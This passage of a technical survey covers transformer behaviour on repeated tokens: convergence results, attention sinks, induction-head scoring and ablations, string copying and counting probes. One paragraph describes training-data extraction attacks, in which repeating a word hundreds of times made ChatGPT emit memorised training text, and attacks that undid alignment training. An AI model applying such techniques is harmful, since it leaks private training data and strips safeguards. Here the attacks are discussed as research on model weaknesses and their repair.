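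Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result that also covers the early copies. If two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's next-token probabilities are nearly the same for both. The fraction depends on the model and the desired accuracy, but not on the length. When a $k$-token prefix is followed by a long run of $n$ copies, replacing the prefix with $k$ more copies changes only $k$ of the $n+k$ tokens and produces a uniform sequence, for which a RoPE model makes the same prediction as for a single copy.

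Two features of recent models change the result slightly:

- With sliding-window attention, the prefix eventually drops out of view, so convergence becomes exact. If the window covers $W$ tokens, copies from number $W$ onward have the single-token state after one layer, and copies from number $2W-1$ onward have it after two.
- The extra softmax term in gpt-oss works like a prefix token whose value is zero. A long run dilutes it too, while a lone token always gives it some attention. The run therefore converges to the state that the token would have without the extra term.

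### Close to the next run, far from the limit

The theorem builds on work by Barbero and colleagues, who compared a sequence with a version in which the last token appears once more. They proved that their final states become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, and called this representational collapse. They first showed that one extra entry in a softmax changes the last token's weight by a vanishing amount. They then showed that if two sets of bounded scores approach each other, so do the attention distributions they produce.

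Barbero and colleagues assume that positional information fades to zero with distance. Pasten and colleagues object that no standard model satisfies this assumption. Yona and colleagues do not need this assumption, and their conclusion is stronger because it establishes a limit, not only ever smaller steps. Steps can shrink to zero without reaching a limit, as in the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grow without bound.

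Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B how many ones a sequence contained, and compared its final-layer states for sequences that differed by a single 1. At about 50 digits, the difference between the states was close to the smallest that the number format could represent. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the states from converging. So the final-layer states for runs of 50 and 51 copies may be nearly indistinguishable, but this doesn't mean that the last copy's state resembles that of a lone token.

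### Repeats needed for a sink

Yona and colleagues report how many repetitions each of four models needs before the repeated token becomes a sink.

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-1-7B | 450 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 1,200 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 4,000 |

The norm of the repeated token's hidden state rises gradually toward that of the start token, so these round numbers do not mark a sudden change. The numbers also depend on the token.

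Yona and colleagues tested this convergence directly in Llama-2 by comparing the first attention layer's output for a single token, without a start token, with its output for the same token repeated after a start token and a short prefix. The distance between the two outputs shrank clearly over 500 repetitions of "cat", "dog", "the" and "bla". The test covers only the first attention layer, but that is where Llama-2 distinguishes first tokens from later ones. The neurons that produce massive activations are one layer later and, judging by the 1,000 repetitions in the table, seem to respond only when the two outputs nearly match.

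In Llama-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" did not turn it into a sink, although these were three of the six tokens in a test with 1,200 repetitions. Sun and colleagues found that nearly every token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary develops massive activations when it stands first. If "dust" is no exception, the theorem implies that a long enough run of it must eventually develop them too. The most likely explanation is that these three tokens converge more slowly and would need a longer run. Feeding each one to the model alone, without a start token, would show whether it has massive activations to converge to.

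### Why 64 copies are not enough

Kiya and colleagues found the opposite in short sequences. In 64-token sequences of the form B A A A..., the A's had no massive activations in the Llama models, and the sink stayed at position 1. The theorem predicts that this cannot last as the sequence grows, since B is a prefix of length one.

A simple calculation shows how both results can be right. Suppose a head scores B higher than each A by $s$. In a sequence of $n$ tokens, the last A gives B an attention weight of

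$$w = \frac{e^s}{e^s + n - 1}$$

With $s = 5$, the weight falls as follows.

| Sequence length $n$ | Weight on B |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.70 |
| 256 | 0.37 |
| 450 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 |

At 64 tokens, the output at the last A is still mostly B's value, but by 4,000 it is 96% A's value. The formula also accounts for the early collapse that Barbero and colleagues measured. At a length of 50, B still receives three quarters of the attention, but one more copy of A lowers that weight by only 0.004.

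The value $s = 5$ is illustrative, and nobody has measured this gap in the models concerned. The value is close to the average spread in the Gemma models, but that spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a text. The example applies to heads that prefer tokens other than the current one, such as those in Llama-2's first layer.

Adding 1 to the score gap $s$ multiplies the number of copies needed to reach a given weight by about 2.7. If all four models formed a sink at the same value of $w$, a difference of only about 2.2 in their score gaps would produce the range from 450 to 4,000 repetitions. The table of repetitions is therefore weak evidence that Llama 3 handles repetition in a fundamentally different way, since a start token that attracts more attention in the first layer would be enough to explain its result.

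Kiya and colleagues also tried lengths of 16, 32, 128 and 256. Sequences with an odd token still had a higher sink rate at position 1 than uniform sequences, except at length 16 with a threshold of 0.2, which even uniform sequences often passed. In Llama-2-7b, the hidden-state norms at length 128 followed the same pattern as at 64. All these sequences are much shorter than the 1,000 repetitions that Yona and colleagues report for this model.

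A single long sequence should show the transition. Because of the causal mask, the 63rd A has the same hidden states whether the sequence ends there or continues for thousands of tokens. In a B A A A sequence of several thousand tokens, Llama-2-7b's early A's should therefore look ordinary, while the late ones should have massive activations and draw some attention away from position 1. Pythia-1b's weak response at length 64 may mean it makes this transition much sooner.

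### Repetition at the front of a text

Without a prefix, two copies are enough, as in A A B A, where the second A shares the first one's massive activations. Peng and colleagues also used no prefix when they repeated the first token of 1,024 web text passages up to eight times. Each passage was at most 64 tokens long, and they left the repeated tokens out of the prediction loss. The table shows how much the loss rose between one copy and eight.

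| Model | Start token repeated | Ordinary first token repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

If the loss is in the usual natural-log units, a rise of 0.70 roughly halves the typical probability of the correct next token, and a rise of 0.34 lowers it by 29%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the second start token added 0.05 to the loss, but each of the last three added 0.12. With an ordinary first token, each increase was between 0.04 and 0.06.

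Peng and colleagues conclude that a first position without a start token gives the Llama models a more stable sink than the start token's own embedding does. The results for all three Llama models fit this conclusion, although the gap between the two kinds of repetition is smaller in Llama-3.1-8B (0.16) than in the other two. Familiarity may also matter, since ordinary text sometimes repeats a word but eight start tokens in a row would hardly ever appear in training data.

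### Effects on the model's output

It takes far fewer repetitions to change a model's predictions than to produce a sink in the middle of a text. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, gave language models up to 30 copies of a noun and measured the probability of that noun as the next word. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at around 20 in the three models tested. When the copies were followed by the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", more copies eventually made the noun less likely in all 13 models. On average, the probability at 30 copies was 14% to 73% below each word's peak.

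Wang also measured how much attention the prediction slot gave to the copies. As the number of copies grew, each received less attention, but their total share increased in the three causal models. The last column of the table shows the total expected at 30 copies if every copy keeps the score it had at three.

| Model | Total, 3 copies | Total, 30 copies | Expected, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
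| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Softmax arithmetic therefore accounts for most of the increase, since ten times as many copies with unchanged scores have ten times the odds of receiving attention. The exception was ModernBERT-large, a model that fills in masked words and can attend in both directions. Its total rose only from 0.09 to 0.14, while the same arithmetic gives 0.50, so the copies' scores must have fallen substantially as their number grew. None of these measurements explains why the probability falls in the new sentence.

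Pasten and colleagues tested how much a few different tokens matter in a longer run by giving models an instruction followed by 190 zeros, then replacing randomly chosen zeros with ones. No model changed its next token in any of 100 trials with a single replacement, and only two models did with nine. Replacements near the end had the most effect, while those near the beginning had almost none. A replacement had much less influence here than B has in B A A A, probably because the instruction had already given every zero a mixed value.

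They also tested a form of attention that multiplies the scores by the logarithm of the sequence length. The models became much more sensitive to the replacements. The weight formula shows why, since $e^s$ becomes $n^s$:

$$w = \frac{n^s}{n^s + n - 1}$$

If $s$ is greater than 1, this weight approaches 1 as the sequence grows, so adding copies no longer dilutes the odd token. The scores are then unbounded, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

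The theorem implies that once the last copy is close to its limit, an ordinary model predicts whatever would follow that token at the start of a text, and an instruction earlier in the prompt has almost no influence. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reported that ChatGPT, after repeating a word several hundred times, could switch to unrelated text, a small part of which came word for word from its training data. Nasr, Rando and colleagues later recovered thousands of training examples with two attacks that undid a model's alignment training (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, 2025).

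Yona and colleagues attribute the derailment to the repeated tokens becoming sinks, which disrupts the model's processing. They do not explain why the output sometimes comes from the training data. In a long run of repeats, the model would both lose the instruction and form extra sinks, so it is also unclear which matters more.

Their repair, which holds the sink neuron at an ordinary value after the first position, also stopped the output from derailing in examples with LLaMA-1. As with Llama-2, the repair had little effect on the other models' scores on the five benchmarks. LLaMA-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but its other scores changed by no more than 0.26. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on each benchmark. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that the repair doesn't fully remove the weakness, since the attention outputs of a long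 run still converge to those of a single token.

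## Random tokens and repeated blocks: finding heads that match content

Many attention heads select tokens by their content. The tokens in a uniform sequence are all the same, so researchers find these heads with sequences whose tokens differ. In an all-distinct sequence such as K D R F W M, no token has an earlier copy for a copy-matching head to attend to. The head's attention then depends on position, on sinks (most of which persist on random input) and on chance similarities between tokens. Averaging over many random sequences largely cancels out the chance similarities.

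Position encoding is not the only source of the remaining position effect. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a blog post about a two-layer model, averages one content-matching head's attention over random sequences of 48 tokens. The head favoured recent tokens, even without the model's position embeddings. The post attributes this to averaging, which shortens value vectors, as in Peng and colleagues' cone model, so later positions contribute shorter vectors to the second layer's keys. This would favour recent tokens if keys that don't match usually have negative scores, since shortening such a key brings its score closer to zero.

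### Where three heads attend from the second B

Repeating a random block adds exact matches. In A B C D A B C D, the B at position 6 has an earlier copy at position 2, and three well-known kinds of head attend to different places from there:

- A previous-token head attends to position 5, the A just before it.
- A duplicate-token head attends to position 2, the earlier B.
- An induction head attends to position 3, the C that followed the earlier B. If it also copies C to the output, the model predicts the next token correctly.

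The table gives the targets for the whole second copy.

| Current token | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 5) | D (4) | A (1) | B (2) |
| B (position 6) | A (5) | B (2) | C (3) |
| C (position 7) | B (6) | C (3) | D (4) |
| D (position 8) | C (7) | D (4) | A (5) |

In the first copy, only the previous-token head has a target. The other two heads have no matching token, and much of their attention may go to a sink.

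A duplicate-token head can work in the first layer because the two B's have the same embedding, but an induction head depends on the output of an earlier layer. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the usual two-step circuit. First, a previous-token head copies the identity of the B at position 2 into the hidden state at position 3. In a later layer, the query from the second B matches the key at position 3, because that key now encodes that the previous token was B. Olsson and colleagues explain that one layer is not enough because a head computes each score from the states at only two positions, and the embedding of C contains nothing about the token before it.

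Heads with the same attention pattern can do different things. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) describes an anti-induction head, which helps a model copy a sequence backwards. In the sequence A B … B, this head attends from the second B to the first, just as a duplicate-token head does. But it copies the A that a previous-token head has stored at the first B, so the model predicts A, the token to the left of the first B.

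On A A A A A A A A, the attention targets no longer differ. Every earlier token matches for a duplicate-token head because it is a copy of the current token, and for an induction head because it follows an A. Without a start token, this includes the first position, where a previous-token head can attend only to itself and so stores A as the "previous" token. All the keys within a head are therefore equal, as follows from the identical-states proof, and only the distance profile can vary the weights. A peak one place back could belong to a previous-token head or to an induction head that prefers nearby tokens. The outputs can't distinguish them either, because each head returns the same value vector wherever it attends.

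### Scores on a repeated block

Olsson and colleagues scored heads on two properties that an induction head must have, prefix matching and copying. Prefix matching is the attention a head gives to the token that would come next if the pattern continued. Copying is the extent to which the head's output raises the attended token's logit, which is the model's raw score for that token coming next, before the softmax. Prefix matching depends on the queries and keys, and copying depends on the values and the output matrix.

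Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the attention part. For a block of $N$ tokens shown twice, the induction score is

$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

For the sequence A B C D A B C D, this score is the average of $\alpha_{5,2}$, $\alpha_{6,3}$ and $\alpha_{7,4}$, so a perfect induction head scores 1. Replacing $i-N+1$ with $i-N$ gives a score for duplicate-token heads, and replacing it with $i-1$ gives one for previous-token heads. On a uniform sequence of eight tokens in a model without position encoding, all three scores are 0.17, whatever the head does on other input.

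The scores form a continuum, so counting induction heads requires a threshold. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses 0.3. At a length of 128, ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 heads above it. Models with a separate copying module had only four, yet they copied random sequences better. The number of induction heads is therefore a poor measure of how well a model copies.

Bajaj and colleagues report surprisingly high scores. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, the average over all heads ranged from 0.26 in Qwen2.5-7B to 0.54 in Mistral-7B-v0.1. By the formula, the average Mistral head would give more than half of its attention to one token among more than a thousand. That would leave little for sinks or previous tokens, and it is hard to reconcile with *Copy-Paste Language Models*, where only a handful of heads score above 0.3. The values they report may be on a different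 scale from the formula. Their ranking of the heads could still be right, and their ablation experiments depend only on the ranking.

Leaving out the start token can distort results here, whereas in the sink experiments its presence is a confound. Olsson and colleagues omitted it from their copying test by mistake, and they warn that without it, some heads that match prefixes in real text score unusually low on the test sequences.

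### Matching by content or by distance

When a block of four tokens repeats, the induction target is always three places back, so a head that attends three places back whatever the tokens are would get a perfect induction score. This is a realistic concern because Cheng and colleagues found heads in three models that attend a fixed distance back, up to four places, even on random tokens. A block of 1,000 tokens makes such a coincidence much less likely, because the head would have to attend exactly 999 places back. Changing the block length is a direct test for fixed-distance heads. With five tokens in the block, the target is four places back, so the score of a head that attends three places back drops from 1 to 0, while an induction head keeps its score.

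Some positional rules pass even this test. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, trained models on sequences with $\ell$ random tokens, a trigger token, an answer, another $\ell$ random tokens, and the trigger again. The model had to give the answer after the second trigger. The second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at $(T+1)/2$, so if $\ell$ is 3, they are at positions 9 and 5. A model that attends to the middle of the sequence therefore gets 100% accuracy for every $\ell$ without matching any tokens.

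Unequal gaps distinguish content matching from the shortcut. With one random token before the first trigger and five between the answer and the second trigger, the sequence still has nine positions, but the answer is at position 3 and the shortcut still selects position 5. A test for content matching should therefore vary the gaps within a sequence as well as its total length.

Kawata and colleagues also worked out when training produces the shortcut. Their one-layer model had absolute position vectors, and its input at each position included the identity of the previous token, so a single layer was enough for induction. When every training sequence had $\ell = 3$, the strongest connection in its attention weights ran from position 9 to position 5. When $\ell$ varied from 3 to 8, the content match dominated. Each gap length needs its own positional connection, whereas sequences of every length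 strengthen the same content match. If a share $q_\ell$ of the training sequences has gap $\ell$, the relative strength of the shortcut is

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

$R$ is 1 for a single gap length and 0.27 for an even mix of 3 to 8. An even mix of 1 to 6 gives 0.41, so longer gaps lower $R$ even when the number of different lengths is the same. Kawata and colleagues prove that the model learns induction if $R$ is below a threshold. This threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because the model has to learn the content match separately for each trigger. Three-layer models with standard training showed the same trend, but the transition was more gradual. Which shortcuts a model with relative position encoding would learn is still an open question.

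Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, addressed a different confound, token identity. Their prompts repeat one anchor token, with random tokens in the gaps, and end on the anchor. They drew new tokens for each of about 5,000 prompts so that no particular token could skew the results for one position. They measured the probability the model assigned to each token that had followed an anchor.

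The distances stayed the same throughout each condition, even when the gap tokens changed. With ten tokens in each gap, the tokens that followed an anchor were 10, 21, 32 and so on places back from the end. A head that always attended ten places back would produce only one peak, but the predictions of all seven models had a peak after every anchor. The peaks also followed the anchors when the spacing changed. Matching by content explains these results much more easily than attending at a fixed distance does.

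Position did affect the size of the peaks. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 favoured tokens that followed later anchors, and Falcon-Mamba favoured those near the beginning. The blog post on recency bias reports a similar effect in its two-layer model. In its test sequences, B followed the first A and C followed the second. After a third A, the model gave B and C about the same probability if both were far back, but it gave C a clearly higher probability if the second A was within four tokens of the end.

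Two of the seven models in *Beyond Semantics* were Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state and have no attention heads. A model can therefore predict the token after an earlier match without induction heads, so showing that a model has them requires examining its internals.

### How much has to match

"Induction head" has two definitions. Elhage and colleagues described a circuit of two heads in a small model. Olsson and colleagues defined the term by behaviour on repeated random tokens, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs. They checked that their scores agree with measures computed from the weights, but only in small models without MLPs. A high score in a large model shows that the head attends to the right token on repeated random tokens, but not that it uses the two-head circuit.

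In a comment published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reports that his team tested how well simple descriptions of attention heads account for what the heads do. They replaced the attention scores of heads in two-layer models with idealised ones and measured how much of each head's contribution to the model's predictions remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of a previous-token head's contribution. For an induction head, attending to the first token and to exact single-token matches recovered about 65%. Matching two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

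A repeated block cannot show how many tokens a head needs to match. At the 50th token of the second copy, the 49 tokens before it also match the first copy, so a head that needs five matching tokens scores almost as well as one that needs only one. Other probes can distinguish these heads. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) found a head that, after A B, attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of that pair. *Repeat After Me* (2024) tested a transformer trained to copy strings on inputs in which one stretch of tokens occurred twice, usually with different continuations. Its accuracy stayed steady when the repeated stretch had up to four tokens and fell when it had five or more, as one would expect if the model finds its place by matching about five tokens.

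A single matching word in a long random list may be too little evidence for Llama-3.1-8B to start copying. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 random words, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. Llama assigned a probability of only 0.001 to the word that had originally come next, while Gemma-2-9b assigned it 0.07. Yet Llama reproduced short lists of letters almost perfectly after seeing examples of the task.

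With only two copies of a block, each token in the second copy has just one earlier match, so the probe cannot show how a head divides its attention among several matches. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and examined a cluster of induction heads in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another to the first, and another to all of them about equally. When the tokens in the third repetition were scrambled, two heads paid almost no attention to that repetition.

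Saanum and Schulz then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each occurring three times. One head at first spread its attention over all the versions, then came to favour earlier copies of the current one. They suggest that the model learns this from its prediction errors. A head that matched several preceding tokens would show the same preference without learning, because the versions contain the same tokens in different orders. But such matching would not easily explain why the preference appeared only later if a version had already recurred by the third phrase, as in their example order.

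### Removing high-scoring heads

If the scores identify the heads that do the copying, removing those heads should damage copying more than removing others. Bajaj and colleagues tested this with lists of 14 different letters. Each model saw nine lists, each followed by a copy, and had to copy a tenth. The table shows how often the model followed a letter with the correct next one. With no heads removed, accuracy was between 0.97 and 1.00 in all four models.

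| Model | Heads removed | Highest induction scores | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 25 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 50 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

Removing the 50 heads with the highest induction scores harmed copying more than removing 50 random heads, most clearly in the instruction-tuned models. The difference was much smaller in the base version of Llama, and removing 100 random heads was enough to destroy copying in the instruction-tuned Qwen. *Beyond Semantics* measured the average probability of the tokens after each anchor and found that removing high-scoring heads lowered it more than removing random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons.

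In a more specific test, Veitsman and colleagues found that removing induction heads ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward copying, while removing anti-induction heads did the reverse. General damage to the model cannot explain this pattern, because each removal serves as a control for the other.

All of these tests use random words or characters. They show that the scores predict copying on artificial lists, which is close to what the scores already measure.

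### Training a model not to copy

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in ordinary text, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more text to work from. In their models, induction heads formed and in-context learning rose sharply during the same short stretch of training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. They rated the evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but only medium and correlational for large models.

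In *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the claim by training a model with little reward for copying. They compared an ordinary model of about a billion parameters with one whose training loss skipped the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the context, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens. The second model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower, and it had fewer and weaker induction heads.

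The effect on other tasks depended on whether the answer was in the prompt. Of 28 tasks that require picking out a word from the prompt, 19 had a significant difference, and the model with less copying did worse on 17 of those. On tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word, it did better on 13 of the 21 with a significant difference. Some of the tasks it did worse on had only a few possible answers, which an ordinary model can often copy from the examples. When Şahin and colleagues removed examples that contained the correct answer, the model with less copying did better on 20 of 21 tasks with a significant difference.

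They also examined the usual measure of in-context learning, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens. The model with less copying did worse on it overall, but slightly better at positions where copying could not give the right answer. Much of the sharp rise that Olsson and colleagues observed may therefore reflect exact copying, which is common in ordinary text.

The training method effectively trains the model to avoid copying, in addition to removing the reward for it. The loss includes a token only if it has not yet followed the preceding token in that context, so wherever the loss applies, the continuation that an induction head would copy is wrong. This fits the finding that the model's ability to repeat natural text declined during training. The model could even benefit from finding the earlier continuation and making it less likely. The experiment shows that a large reduction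 in copying can leave performance on the other tasks intact, which is strong evidence against the broader claim. It does not show that a model can learn those tasks with no induction heads at all, because about a third of the ordinary model's accuracy on random repetition remained.

### Copying strings with unique and repeated tokens

A model could copy a string by position or by content. To copy by content, it finds the last token it wrote in the original string and copies the token that follows. Repeated tokens make this harder. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch to copy strings with and without repeated tokens. Models trained on strings of up to 40 distinct tokens copied strings of 50 distinct tokens perfectly. When the strings used only two symbols, the models failed at lengths beyond those in training.

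Their explanation is that an induction head solves the first task at any length, while the second requires arithmetic on positions. To copy a string of length $N$ by position, the model must always attend $N$ places back. This is the same fixed-distance attention that can imitate an induction head on a repeated block, except that the distance must change with the length of the string.

When a string uses only two symbols, matching more tokens helps locate the current position only up to a point. A string of length 50 has 46 stretches of five symbols, but only 32 different ones are possible, so some must repeat. A random string of that length still contains an average of 0.8 identical pairs of ten-symbol stretches. A uniform string is the extreme case, because matching cannot locate the current position however many tokens are compared.

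*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) compares the two methods by measuring how much attention trained models give to a token at the right position with the wrong preceding tokens, and to one at the wrong position with the right preceding tokens. The models attended more to the token with the right preceding tokens. Models trained on data with less repetition were better at copying longer strings. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) instead changes the architecture, applying the same layers repeatedly, with more steps for harder problems. It reports better results at new lengths than its baselines.

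Veitsman and colleagues found that large pretrained Llama and Qwen models copied strings with repeated characters almost perfectly up to length 50. This doesn't show that the models have overcome the problem, because the strings used letters and digits, which makes them far easier to copy than strings of two symbols. If the characters are drawn evenly from 62, a random string of length 50 has on average about 0.3 pairs of identical two-character stretches, so matching two or three characters is nearly always enough to find the right place to copy from.

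The errors returned when Veitsman and colleagues asked the models to copy longer passages, of about 500 tokens of scrambled placeholder Latin. Almost all the errors began at a token that had different continuations elsewhere in the passage, so matching that token alone does not determine the next one. This evidence is weaker if such tokens are common, because errors would then often start at them by chance.

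Further training did not remove the difference. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200 tokens. The model copied strings of unique tokens perfectly, forwards and backwards, but its accuracy dropped on strings with repeats.

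## Repeated against distinct words in a counting task

Counting tasks show whether a model uses what its attention and hidden states contain, because the right answer is a single known number. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh gave five small instruction-tuned models three ten-word lists. The first repeated "apple" ten times, the second replaced the fifth "apple" with "banana", and the third had ten different words. These are the models' answers when spaces separated the words.

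| Model | Ten apples (correct: 10) | Nine apples, one banana (correct: 9) | Ten different words (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B counted ten different words correctly but answered 8 when the list was "apple" repeated ten times. Every list was exactly ten tokens long, so tokenization doesn't explain the difference. But the repetition may not be the whole cause either, because the models were asked how many times "apple" appears in one prompt and how many words the list contains in the other.

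Each answer is also a single observation. Venkatesh ran every prompt with ten random seeds but always took the most probable token, so all ten runs had to give the same answer. Small changes to the prompt changed the answers a lot. Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10 to five phrasings of the apple question, and it counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the apples. Commas did not help Llama-3.2-1B with the apples, and when they were added to ten different words, its answer changed from the correct 10 to 14. That model did better with repeated digits, answering 10 for ten copies of "1" or "0" and 9 for ten copies of "7".

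Some of the Qwen results conflict. In the paper's main results, Qwen2.5-1.5B counts comma-separated apples correctly, but according to an appendix, no separator helped. Qwen2.5-7B answers 8 for the banana list in the main results, but the appendix implies it answered 10.

Repetition can make counting harder, but models also miscount lists without repeats. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, gave seven larger models lists of 3 to 15 different items. Qwen2.5-32B correctly counted all its lists of ten common words but only 5% of those with eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Accuracy rose to at least 97% in the three models prompted to list the items before answering.

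### Attention over the list

One possible explanation for the apple errors is that attention collapses onto a few of the copies. Venkatesh tested this by measuring entropy, which is highest when attention is evenly spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{10} p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is word $j$'s share of the attention that the prompt's last token gives to the list. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 2.30. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average over all layers was 2.17 for ten apples and 2.13 with the banana. The two values were at least as close in the other four models. Venkatesh concluded that attention sinks do not explain the failure.

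The comparison with the banana list is a poor test, because no model counted that list correctly either. A list of ten different words would be more useful, but the paper gives no entropy for one. Comparing models is more informative. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which miscounted the apples, had an entropy of 2.05, and Qwen2.5-3B, which counted them correctly, had 2.04. Such similar entropies make a collapse within the list an unlikely cause of the miscount.

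The entropy gives little information about attention sinks because its calculation leaves out the start token and the instruction. A head that gives 99% of its attention to the start token and 0.1% to each word would still have the maximum entropy. Venkatesh reports that the start token received the most attention at every layer for all three lists, so a sink was always present, but the entropy could not show whether the sink's strength changed.

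Entropy also changes little when one word gets more attention than the others. If the banana gets three times as much attention as each apple, the entropy falls only from 2.30 to 2.21. In Qwen2.5-3B, the banana got two to four times as much attention as an apple in 10 of the 36 layers, yet the average entropy changed by just 0.01. Averaging over heads also hides differences between them. In layer 28, one head gave the banana 5.9 times as much attention as an apple, while the average over the layer's heads was 0.36 times.

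Venkatesh interprets the extra attention as the model detecting the banana but failing to correct its count. A simpler explanation is that the banana has a different key, which some heads happen to score higher. That can occur without the model representing that one item should not count.

The lists are also too short to test long repetition. Yona and colleagues needed between 450 and 4,000 copies to turn a repeated token into an attention sink in four other models. Even if all of a head's attention to the apples shifted to one of them, its output would change little as long as the copies had similar value vectors.

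### How the count becomes available

Venkatesh next looked for the count in the hidden states using a linear probe, a regression that predicts the number of apples from the residual stream at the prompt's last token. The 13 prompts had 3 to 15 apples, and the probe predicted the count for each prompt after fitting the other 12. In Llama-3.2-1B, its $R^2$ was −0.17 at the embeddings and above 0.99 from layer 1 onward.

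The score at the embeddings is exactly the score expected from an input with no information about the count. Every prompt ends with the same token, so the probe can only guess the mean of the other 12 counts. This gives $R^2 = 1 - (13/12)^2 \approx -0.17$.

The count appears after one layer, although by the identical-states proof a RoPE model can't distinguish three bare copies from thirty. The likely reason is that these apples come after a start token and an instruction, whose share of attention falls with each additional apple. This is an inference, which Venkatesh did not test. Suppose a first-layer head at the last token attends equally to $n$ apples and 30 other tokens. The apples' share is then

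$$\frac{n}{n+30}$$

The share is 0.09 for three apples, 0.25 for ten and 0.33 for fifteen. A straight line fitted to the 13 shares predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.99, so one averaging head would be enough to explain the probe's success.

Work on other models makes this plausible. *Understanding Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes networks that count by comparing tokens through attention and adding up the matches along a "counter direction" in the embedding space. The paper relates this method to an earlier one-layer solution that relies on a start token. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2026), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues found that individual tokens in a list of repeated items carry information about the count so far. Removing the start token, instruction and chat formatting from Venkatesh's prompts would test the inference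 directly. The probe's score in a RoPE model should then be −0.17 at every layer.

The probe may be measuring prompt length rather than the count, because each apple makes the prompt one token longer. Venkatesh reports no control that separates the two. Padding the instruction so that every prompt had the same length would separate them.

A readable count does not guarantee a correct answer, either. At the final layer, the probe's $R^2$ was higher in Llama-3.2-3B (0.93), which failed to count ten apples correctly, than in Qwen2.5-3B (0.86) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.84), which both succeeded.

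Ait Hou and colleagues found the same gap with different words. When their models answered wrongly, a probe still recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list, so it had not learned a direction along which values keep growing with the count.

*RepProbe* (2026) reports that when a video model is asked to count repeated actions, a probe can read the count from the model's internal state, but the model misreports it. The paper points out that the output head, like the probe, applies a linear map to the final state, so it could in principle read whatever the probe reads. However, the head has to score the whole vocabulary, while the probe is trained only to count.

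The attention-share formula also predicts that large counts will be harder to tell apart. Going from 3 to 4 apples changes the share by 0.027, but going from 50 to 51 changes it by only 0.005. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar pattern in two models with about 30 billion parameters. The average hidden states for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for neighbouring low counts, although a linear probe could still recover the count when the model's answer was wrong.

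### The late MLP that changes the answer

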